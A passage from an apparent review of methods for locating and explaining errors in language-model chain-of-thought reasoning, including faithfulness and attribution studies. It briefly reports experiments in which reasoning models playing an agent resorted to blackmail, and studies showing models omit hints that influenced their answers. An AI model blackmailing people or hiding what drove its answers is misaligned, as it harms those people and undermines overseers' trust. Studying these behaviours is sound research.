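A checker that marks every solution correct scores 0, because a is 0. When Zheng and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 across the four problem sets and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. The process reward model they trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, and Math-Shepherd scored 31.5. All but one of the models did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K.

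Work from 2026 has mostly tried to train scorers more cheaply. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* beat a comparable supervised model by 9.2%, but an older Qwen scorer trained with far more step-level supervision still did better overall. A scorer trained on automatically generated labels did very badly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) replaces human labels with a language model's own judgments, which are distilled into a scorer. This saves money, but the scorer may also miss the same errors as the language model.

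### Comparing a solution with correct ones

Checkers of these kinds usually judge one solution by itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, compare it with other attempts at the same problem. Correct solutions can differ in wording and order, but they tend to pass through the same intermediate results. A step that appears in none of them is therefore suspicious. The method needs only the written text, so researchers can apply it to models whose internals are closed to them:

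1. Sample 20 solutions to the question.
2. Separate those with correct final answers from the rest.
3. Compare each step of the solution under examination with the correct solutions.
4. Give a high score to steps that match and flag those that don't.

Liu and colleagues call this score "confidence", but it measures fit with correct solutions and has nothing to do with how certain the model was when it wrote the step. They derive it from a principle called the information bottleneck:

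min_Z I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

X is the solution, Z is a weighted selection of its steps, and Y is whether the solution is correct. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours keeping few steps, the second favours keeping those that predict correctness, and β sets the balance between the two. Neither of the method's two variants calculates these terms directly.

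The simpler variant, NIBS, requires no training. For step j of solution i, which is t_ij, the score is an average over the correct solutions S:

c_ij = E_S [ Agg { sim(t_ij, t′) : t′ ∈ S } ]

Here sim measures how similar two steps are, and Agg takes either the highest similarity within each correct solution or the mean. The choice of sim matters because a measure of general similarity could treat "Dee comes between Ben and Cal" and "Dee may or may not come between Ben and Cal" as a match, since they share many words. Liu and colleagues also tried a model that judges whether one sentence entails another, which should handle this pair better.

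The other variant, GIBS, represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them. An algorithm finds the largest part that the graph shares with the graph of each correct solution. The target for a step, m_ij, is the fraction of correct solutions whose shared part includes it. Liu and colleagues then trained a small neural network on 2,000 graphs to predict scores p by minimising this loss:

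H(p) + λ CE(p, m)

The entropy term H pushes each score towards 0 or 1, and the cross-entropy term CE pushes it towards the target. Once trained, the network can score a new solution without being given the right answer.

The results below are AUROC values for GIBS. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random correct step above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model that wrote the solutions | GSM8K | MoreHopQA | MATH |
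|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

GIBS had the highest AUROC in seven of the nine cases, but on competition mathematics it was only moderately better than guessing for two of the three models. Liu and colleagues also scored the methods on first errors alone on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, where GIBS reached 0.62, 0.79 and 0.68 for the three models. For Phi-4, the entropy of the model's own token probabilities did just as well.

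GPT-4o labeled the steps in these tests. On MoreHopQA it also decided which final answers were correct, so the same mistakes could affect both the reference solutions and the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of a similar circularity when one family of judges provides both the training reward and the final evaluation. Human checks are more reassuring. People examined 50 wrong MoreHopQA solutions from each of two models, and the step they considered wrong was the lowest-scoring one in 40 of the DeepSeek solutions and 30 of the Phi-4 solutions. On PRM800K, which has human labels, the best version of NIBS reached 0.82 and GIBS 0.66. The PRM800K solutions are ordinary prose, with little explicit structure for a graph to represent.

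Liu and colleagues report a result for GIBS that looks too good. They state that only 18.7% of the steps it flagged in DeepSeek's MATH solutions, the lowest-scoring 20%, were correct. But in their main results, 63.6% of the remaining steps were correct, compared with about 62% of the steps kept by a near-random method. For those figures to hold, more than half of the flagged steps would have to be correct. The two analyses may have used different samples.

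The method also depends on how much the correct solutions have in common. Suppose nine correct solutions to the question about Dee explain that no chain of premises connects her to Ana, and a tenth tries two possible ages for Dee. The step "Suppose Dee is 50" is sound but matches nothing in the other nine. Both of Liu and colleagues' formulas average over all the correct solutions, so a step like this would usually get a low score, although they argue that an unusual step can score highly if it appears in at least one correct solution.

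The experts who labelled ProcessBench found that faulty reasoning can also lead to correct final answers. If several solutions with correct answers contain the same bad step, comparing them will make that step look correct.

The opposite problem arises when every sample is wrong, because there is nothing to compare with. When the right answer is unknown, Liu and colleagues suggest treating the majority answer as correct. On MoreHopQA this made almost no difference for Phi-4, but the AUROC for Llama fell from 0.65 to 0.57. Only about 28% of the solutions the majority vote selected for Llama matched those with correct answers. If 18 of 20 samples placed Dee between Ben and Cal, a majority vote would treat that step as correct and flag the two solutions that got it right.

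### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A step can follow from the premises and still be the wrong one to take. Saparov and He showed this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) with PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles that a program generates from simple logical statements. Because the sentences follow a fixed grammar, another program can translate each step of a model's answer back into logic and check it. Many of the puzzles use invented categories such as "wumpus" so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world.

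In one of Saparov and He's examples, Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores and no carnivore is herbivorous. The model has to decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The proof goes from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous. But the puzzle also states that carnivores are mammals, so after "Fae is a carnivore" the model might write "Fae is a mammal." This step is valid but doesn't help. Saparov and He call a step misleading if its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not.

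The largest model tested was a version of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model based on GPT-3. On puzzles with invented categories that required five inferences, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. Yet in its failed proofs, the first departure from the correct proof was most often a valid but misleading step. The model sometimes returned to the correct proof, but this became less likely the longer it had been away from it. Smaller models made more invalid steps. These models are very old, and current reasoning models are far better at backtracking, so the rates are weak evidence about systems in use today.

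A logic solver and a careful human looking for the first error would both approve "Fae is a mammal". If the model later wrote an invalid step, both would identify that step as the error, although the proof had already gone off course. Stepwise Confidence Attribution might do better because it would give a low score to a detour that no correct solution contains, but it would also give a low score to a harmless detour.

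### Failures in systems of several agents

These difficulties grow when language models act as agents that use tools such as web browsers and pass work to one another. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. For each failure, a checker must name the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error.

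Their definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the run after someone corrects agent i's action at step t and adjusts the later actions accordingly. Then:

Δ_{i,t}(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and 0 otherwise

If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Because the later actions are also corrected, fixing the first mistake should always lead to success if the task is possible. Taken literally, the formula would therefore make the first mistake decisive even if the agents had recovered from it and failed for another reason.

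Three experts read the logs and looked for the most serious mistake. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. When an agent failed to find something on the web, they had to revisit the pages to see whether the information was there, because the log alone would not have shown who was at fault.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. They gave it the whole log, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. On logs from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

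*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with an iterative process in which a judge proposes a faulty step and gives reasons, and a set of evaluators assesses both. It located the faulty step in over 20% of failures from hand-crafted systems and over 50% of those from automatically generated systems. On the ReasonEval datasets, which contain errors in mathematical reasoning, its accuracy was over 80%. These results suggest that methods that work well on mathematics can still miss most errors in realistic agent logs.

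### Why the location isn't an explanation

A checker can find a real error that had no effect on the answer. Von Recum and colleagues took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models, inserted a wrong step written by another model, and let the original model continue. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer almost every time, although early errors did more damage. The test may overstate how often models recover from their own errors, because it used only problems that all nine had already solved, and a model may find another model's mistake easier to reject than its own.

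Even when the step did matter, its cause can remain unclear. In one ProcessBench problem, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found the error and tested the identity with θ = 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs. This explains well why the step is wrong, but not why Qwen2 made it. Qwen2 may have confused the identity with the corresponding one for sines, which is true, or it may have chosen a formula because it would bring the angle into the required range, and the written step would be the same in either case.

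## Which written steps caused the answer?

A false step helps explain a wrong answer only if the answer would probably have been different without it. To test this, researchers delete, edit or regenerate parts of a chain of thought and measure how the answer changes. Written steps often influence the answer, but how much varies widely between tasks and models. The most influential step may contain no error.

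### Does the written reasoning affect the answer at all?

A model could settle on an answer from the question alone and then write reasoning that makes no difference to it. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such post-hoc reasoning in a model with 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight multiple-choice tests and altered its reasoning in four ways:

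- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model write the rest.
- They replaced all of it with rows of dots.

The table shows how much the first two changes affected the answers on five of the tests. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a higher score means it changed more often.

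| Test | Cutting off | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra problems but hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no gain in accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, which suggests that any benefit came from the content of the steps.

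Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without reasoning, so its answers depended less on the steps.

These chains of thought averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. The test with added mistakes is also ambiguous, because an unchanged answer could mean either that the answer did not depend on the written reasoning or that the model corrected the mistake.

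### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Anthropic took a different approach in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in April 2025. Its researchers planted a known cause in the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They added hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A hint might be somebody's opinion about the answer, a visual pattern or a clue in the question's metadata. The researchers then considered only the cases in which the hint had influenced the answer:

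faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rate as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the text includes everything that influenced the answer.

Young used the same six categories of hint to test 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. The rates were mostly higher than in the Anthropic study, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone, but 35.5% for consistency hints.

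Measured faithfulness depends on how researchers decide what counts as a mention, so the newer figures don't prove that models have become more faithful. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in what they show the user. However, a keyword can also appear because the model is restating the prompt, so the gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

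Other aspects of the hint also affect how often a model mentions it, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the placement and form of the cue also matter.

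Failing to mention a hint also doesn't mean that the written steps had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and an experiment by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, shows how the steps can carry a hint's influence. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU with hints such as a professor's support for a wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each one they chose a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they did the following:

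1. They cut the chain of thought off after a given sentence.
2. They attached the remaining part to the same question without the hint.
3. They let the model continue 100 times and counted how often it gave the wrong answer.
4. They repeated this for every sentence.

The model reached the wrong answer more often when more of the original reasoning was kept, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

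A hint can make it hard to blame a single step for a wrong answer. It can bias which facts the model recalls and whether the model goes back to check them, yet every sentence may still look acceptable. A search for the first false statement would then find the error late or not at all.

### Replacing a step and regenerating the rest

Cutting off the reasoning shows what the model would answer at that moment. It can miss a step that matters because of what the model writes later. For example, deciding to try another method may not change an immediate answer, but the new method may lead to a different one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, solve this by letting the model finish its reasoning. To measure the influence of sentence S_i, they proceed as follows:

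1. Keep the reasoning up to and including S_i, and have the model finish it 100 times.
2. Go back to just before S_i, and have the model write a new sentence T_i and everything after it, again 100 times.
3. Discard the cases where T_i means roughly the same as S_i.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The third step is necessary because the model will often write the same thought in other words, which would make an important sentence seem to have no effect. The researchers measure similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. They then define the sentence's counterfactual importance as:

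importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

A is the final answer with the original sentence, A′ is the final answer with a replacement, and T_i ≉ S_i means that the replacement differs in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln[ P(a) / Q(a) ]

Take step 2 of the solution about Ana and Dee, "Dee is older than Cal, so Dee comes between Ben and Cal." Suppose that 90 of 100 continuations end in "yes" when step 2 stays, and 30 of 100 do when a different step replaces it. The rest end in "cannot tell". The importance of step 2 is then:

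0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions changes the result, since the divergence of the first distribution (90% "yes") from the second (30% "yes") is only about 0.79 nats. Scores from studies that use different orders therefore aren't comparable.

The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a step helped or harmed. For an error, the change in how often the model gives the wrong answer is easier to interpret. Here, step 2 raised that rate by 60 percentage points. The 30 continuations that still end in "yes" show that the model can also make the mistake in some other way.

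The embeddings are a weak point, as in other methods that compare steps by similarity. If a hedged version of step 2 counts as similar to the original, the procedure will discard the replacement that matters most.

### Which sentences turned out to matter

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems from the MATH benchmark that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged about 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence means generating more than 14,000 per solution.

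Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier step, influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. Interrupting the model and forcing an immediate answer instead made calculations appear to matter most. The two methods measure different effects, since a calculation may change the model's current answer a lot, but replacing it will change little if an earlier plan made it nearly inevitable.

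One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of eventually getting the right answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which introduced the idea of converting the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because that sentence changes the plan without giving a result. In an Alignment Forum summary of the research, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who judge importance by reading the text will often miss the most influential sentences.

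Their paper also includes two measures that use the network's internals. For the first, the researchers recorded how much attention each sentence received from later sentences. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a small number of earlier sentences, mostly those containing plans, expressions of uncertainty or checks of earlier work. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. However, attention doesn't establish that a sentence had an effect, and the researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position distorts this measure.

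The second internal measure is closer to an experiment. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for every token in each later sentence. The results showed which sentences depended directly on which others. In the base-16 problem, the measure linked the decision to recheck the answer with the discovery that 20 and 19 didn't match, and then with the explanation of the leading zero.

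The three measures agree only loosely. The rank correlation with the resampling results was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For sentences fewer than five apart, the blocked-attention correlation rose to 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, since the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. But the correlations are too low for one measure to replace another in explaining why a particular solution failed.

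### When a deleted step comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea. If the model skips step 2, it may still write "Dee must be just above Cal" three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to resample before an idea stays away, and call this number its resilience. They also define a stricter version of importance, which uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

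importance⁺⁺(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

They applied both measures to a scenario in which reasoning models, playing an AI agent, sometimes resort to blackmail. The models' reasoning included sentences about their own survival that read like a motive. But it took only about one to four attempts to remove these sentences, and removing them hardly affected the decision (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more influence. A reason stated in the text can therefore have almost no effect on the outcome.

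### AttriCoT's cheaper estimate

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a method called AttriCoT. It measures how much each part of the existing text raised the probability of each later part, without regenerating any text. The method divides the question into units x_1, …, x_S and the response into units y_1, …, y_T, usually sentences.

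The method uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. Here, there is one equation for each unit of the response:

log P(y_t | x, y_<t) = Σ_s α_s,t I(x_s) + Σ_τ<t β_τ,t I(y_τ) + γ_t + u_t

The left side is the log probability that the model gives to unit y_t after everything before it. I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the researchers have removed it. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores of the earlier units, γ is a constant, and u covers everything else. To estimate the scores, AttriCoT works in three stages:

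1. Remove one unit from the text.
2. Run the network over the shortened text once, and record the average log probability per token of each remaining unit of the response.
3. After doing this for every unit, fit the equations by linear regression.

In the basic version, a unit's score is the drop in average log probability when that unit is missing, unless the researchers add a penalty that shrinks the scores. For the question about Ana and Dee, the prompt might have four units (three premises and the question) and the response another four (three steps and "yes"). AttriCoT would need eight runs for the removals and one for the original. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, and running the model over existing text takes much less compute than having it write a new solution.

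AttriCoT's scores are limited to direct effects. If AttriCoT removes step 2, the text still contains step 3's claim that Ben is older than Dee, so the final "yes" would stay probable and step 2 would get a low score for it. To find the influence of step 2, a researcher has to follow two links, from "yes" back to step 3 and from step 3 back to step 2. AttriCoT scores each link separately, while resampling from step 2 would capture their combined effect.

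Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets. For each method, they removed the units it ranked highest, up to 20% of the total, and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, AttriCoT scored between 3% and 19% higher than the better of two versions of the blocked-attention measure from *Thought Anchors*. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, its lead was less than 4%, and for Qwen3-8B the blocked-attention measure scored slightly higher. Language models prompted to rank the units did much worse, even GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger than the models whose reasoning it ranked.

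The comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT because the test measures what AttriCoT estimates, which is how much removing text lowers the probability of later text. The rival method measures changes in the model's predictions for every possible token. Wei and colleagues also didn't compare AttriCoT with full resampling, so it is unclear how well AttriCoT's scores predict whether the final answer would change.

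### Searching for the sentence where a solution fails

Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, keeps the resampling but uses far less of it. This work in progress assumes that a failed solution has one turning point τ, where the chance of eventually reaching the right answer drops from p₁ to p₂:

p(correct after t) = p₁ if t < τ, and p₂ if t ≥ τ

The algorithm starts by assuming that τ could be anywhere, that p₁ is around 50% and that p₂ is around 5%. It has the model finish the solution from one sentence, checks whether the answer is right, and updates the probability of each possible turning point. Then it chooses the sentence where another attempt should be most informative. Merck tested it on the ten incorrect solutions from *Thought Anchors* and found reasonable turning points with about 100 continuations per solution, roughly a hundredth of the original number.

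The clearest case comes from a problem that requires counting how often the digit 4 appears in the numbers up to 488. The model correctly counted 48 fours in the units place up to 480. For 481 to 488, it wrote that the units digits run from 1 to 8, "so 4 doesn't appear", although 484 ends in 4. This is a faulty inference, because the model drew a conclusion that contradicts its own correct premise. The algorithm placed the turning point at this sentence.

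But Merck developed the algorithm on that same problem, so its success there doesn't show how well it works on others. The algorithm always looks for a single drop, even if the solution has several errors or recovers and fails again. It also doesn't yet check whether there is a turning point. Ten solutions are too few to estimate how often it finds the right sentence.

### Influential steps and faulty steps

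The digit-counting sentence is both false and influential, but often a sentence has only one of these properties. Sentence 13 of the base-16 solution changed the outcome more than any other sentence, but it was a sensible proposal with no error. A sound step, such as a valid detour in one of Saparov and He's puzzles, can also lower the chance of success, and an algorithm that searches for the largest drop might flag it.

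In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, false steps often had no influence on the answer, and models usually recovered from a wrong step inserted into their reasoning. They also tended to recover when the inserted text was a false mathematical "fact", the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters. Results were similar in mathematics, science and logic. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in the same solution, with some reasoning between them.

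Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording all the reasoning so far reduced the share to about 7%, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the inserted errors. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that rewording did little harm, but their model's short chains of reasoning probably contained little self-correction for rewording to remove.

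Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. Their evidence only partly supports this, because rewording may change more than the level of doubt. They tested doubt more directly by adding "Wait" after the insertion. The share of logic problems on which most continuations succeeded then rose by less than one percentage point for wrong steps, compared with 7 to 21 points for unrelated reasoning. There was little room for improvement after wrong steps, but the result gives no strong reason to think that doubt alone is enough for a model to recover from a false inference.

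Combining the two kinds of test can therefore help diagnose a real failure. A checker can identify the false steps, and resampling from each of them can show which ones changed the answer. If the wrong answer stays just as common after a false step is replaced, either something else caused it or the model can reach it in several ways.

### Does the experiment change what it measures?

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a master's project at Brown University, argues that editing a step can change how the model uses it. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. To calculate 111 + 435, for instance, the model adds 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed a digit in one written sum, so that "511 + 30" became "611 + 30", and checked what the model wrote next. It should write 641 if it relies on the edited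 text, but if it writes 541, it must have got the number elsewhere.

On average across the steps, the model followed the altered text 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it reproduced the altered number about half the time. These results would usually be taken to mean that much of the written working doesn't affect the answer.

Kang and colleagues then recorded the model's attention patterns from 20 unaltered additions and forced the model to use these patterns while it processed the altered text. The table shows how often the model followed the altered number at the second addition.

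| Attention during the altered run | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other altered runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered runs | 73.3% |

This suggests that the model normally uses the written number but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong. If so, the edit disabled the dependence it was supposed to reveal. The middle row is a control, showing that fixing the attention patterns doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered number.

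In 2023, Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to a model's written reasoning and counted an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. In a sample of 60 altered additions that Kang and colleagues let the model finish, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% (the identical figure in the table is a coincidence) and carried it through to the end in only 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right sum by inventing an extra step or ignoring its own working. A high rate of unchanged answers can therefore come largely from error correction, so it is weak evidence of whether the original steps mattered.

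But the objection also applies to the experiment that supports it. Forcing attention patterns from one problem onto another is a more drastic intervention than changing a digit, and it could activate a dependence that the model doesn't normally have. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which interventions produced such false positives. So 73.3% is no more certain to be the natural rate than 21.1%. Three-digit addition is also so easy that the model can recompute the sum from the question, which would be harder to do with a long proof.

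The best reply comes from earlier work by Macar and colleagues. They agree that artificial edits can trigger error correction, and recommend using only text that the model might plausibly have written at that point. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts changed the final decision very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated in context had much larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

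This reply works particularly well for explaining errors that a model has actually made. The model generated both the faulty step and the resampled alternatives, so neither should be unusual input for it. Methods that block attention or leave gaps in the text lack this advantage. Bogdan and colleagues concede that blocking attention makes the model process information in a way it doesn't normally encounter, and removing whole sentences, as AttriCoT does, may cause the same problem.

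Resampling can't answer every question about a step, though. If a model almost never writes "611 + 30" by itself, resampling produces few if any examples of what it would do next, so Kang and colleagues could hardly have run their test this way. Replacing a sentence with one of a different meaning may also change more than the researcher intends. If "Let me list every possible order" replaces step 2, it removes a false claim but also introduces a better method, and both changes contribute to the drop in wrong answers.

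## Which premise or retrieved passage did the model misuse?

Resampling can show that step 2 caused the wrong "yes", but not what in the prompt led the model to write that step. Researchers trace a statement back to its sources by removing parts of the prompt, linking each step to the statements it depends on, or following the calculation backward through the network. These methods work best when the model overlooked something and reveal much less when it drew the wrong conclusion from the right statements.

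### Four ways to go wrong with a passage

Suppose a model is given passages from a search system and asked who is older, Ana, who was born in 1991, or Dee, who was born in the year the Hubble telescope went into orbit. Hubble went into orbit in 1990, so Dee is older. The model could wrongly answer "Ana" for at least four reasons.

| Failure | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | No passage gives the launch year, and the model guesses 1992. | The date is missing from the retrieved text. |
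| Ignored | The launch passage is there, but the model takes 1993, the year of a repair mission, from another passage. | Removing the launch passage changes nothing, while removing the other one does. |
| Overridden | The passage is there, but the model uses 1992, which it learned in training. | The model also gives 1992 when it has no passages. |
| Used in an invalid inference | The model writes "1990", then reasons that Ana is older because 1991 is the larger number. | The written date is correct and depends on the passage. |

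The second and third failures can be hard to tell apart. An overridden passage may still raise the probability of 1990, but by too little to change the answer. Removing it would then make the wrong date more probable, whereas removing an ignored passage would have no effect. In practice, cases range between the two.

Asking a model about a passage doesn't establish whether the passage affected its answer. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examines questions that require two documents, where the first identifies a person or thing and the second describes it. Sometimes a model answered the whole question correctly but could not identify that person or thing from the first document. Erasing parts of the input showed that the first document still contributed to the correct answer.

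The table also leaves out misread and invented premises. A model that misread 1990 as 1996 in the launch passage would still depend on that passage. When a model invents a premise, as reasoning models do when they add edges to graph-colouring problems, there is no passage to remove.

### Removing passages at random

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to write it. The difference matters for errors because a sentence that the model misread can cause a false statement without supporting it.

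ContextCite looks for causes by removing many sources at once:

1. Divide the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list v of zeros and ones, with an even chance of each, and remove every source marked 0.
3. Run the model over the shortened prompt and the original response, and record f(v), the probability it now gives that response.
4. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit a linear model to the results.

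The linear model has this form:

ln[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ] ≈ b + Σ_j w_j v_j

The left side is the log odds of the response. Log odds are easier to predict with a straight line than a probability is because they have no upper or lower limit. The constant b is the prediction when every source is removed, and w_j is the score of source j. A positive score means the source made the response more likely. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero.

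This penalty is why so few runs are enough. A statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of those sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. After 32 runs, ContextCite attributed the answer mainly to two of them. Running a smaller model in place of the original would reduce the computation further, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller models produce less faithful scores.

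Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by having Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini answer questions about Wikipedia articles and summarize news stories. They removed the highest-scoring sentences from the context and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. ContextCite consistently did better than scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi. In another test, the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context that changed the response, so they knew the cause. ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time, although an order to ignore everything else is probably easier to find than an ordinary premise.

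In the ContextCite experiments, Llama-3-8B scored higher when it answered questions again using only the sentences that had most influenced its first answer. This shouldn't have helped if the model had relied on the wrong sentences the first time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues infer that the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misinterprets them because irrelevant text distracts it.

### Three premises that act together

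ContextCite's linear model assumes that each source adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever else is present. The example about Dee shows how this can fail. The wrong ranking uses all three premises: Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Dee is older than Cal. Suppose the model says "yes" with 90% probability when it has all three and 10% when any is missing. Fitting the linear model to all eight subsets, without the LASSO penalty, gives each premise a score of ln 3, or about 1.10. The fit is poor:

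| Premises kept | Actual probability of "yes" | Probability from the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 50% |
| Any two | 10% | 25% |
| Any one | 10% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 4% |

A model for which each premise independently tripled the odds of "yes" would get exactly the same scores, although it would be reasoning quite differently. To distinguish them, researchers can calculate an interaction index. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives a standard version for any number of inputs. With three premises i, j and k, and with g as the log odds of "yes", it reduces to this:

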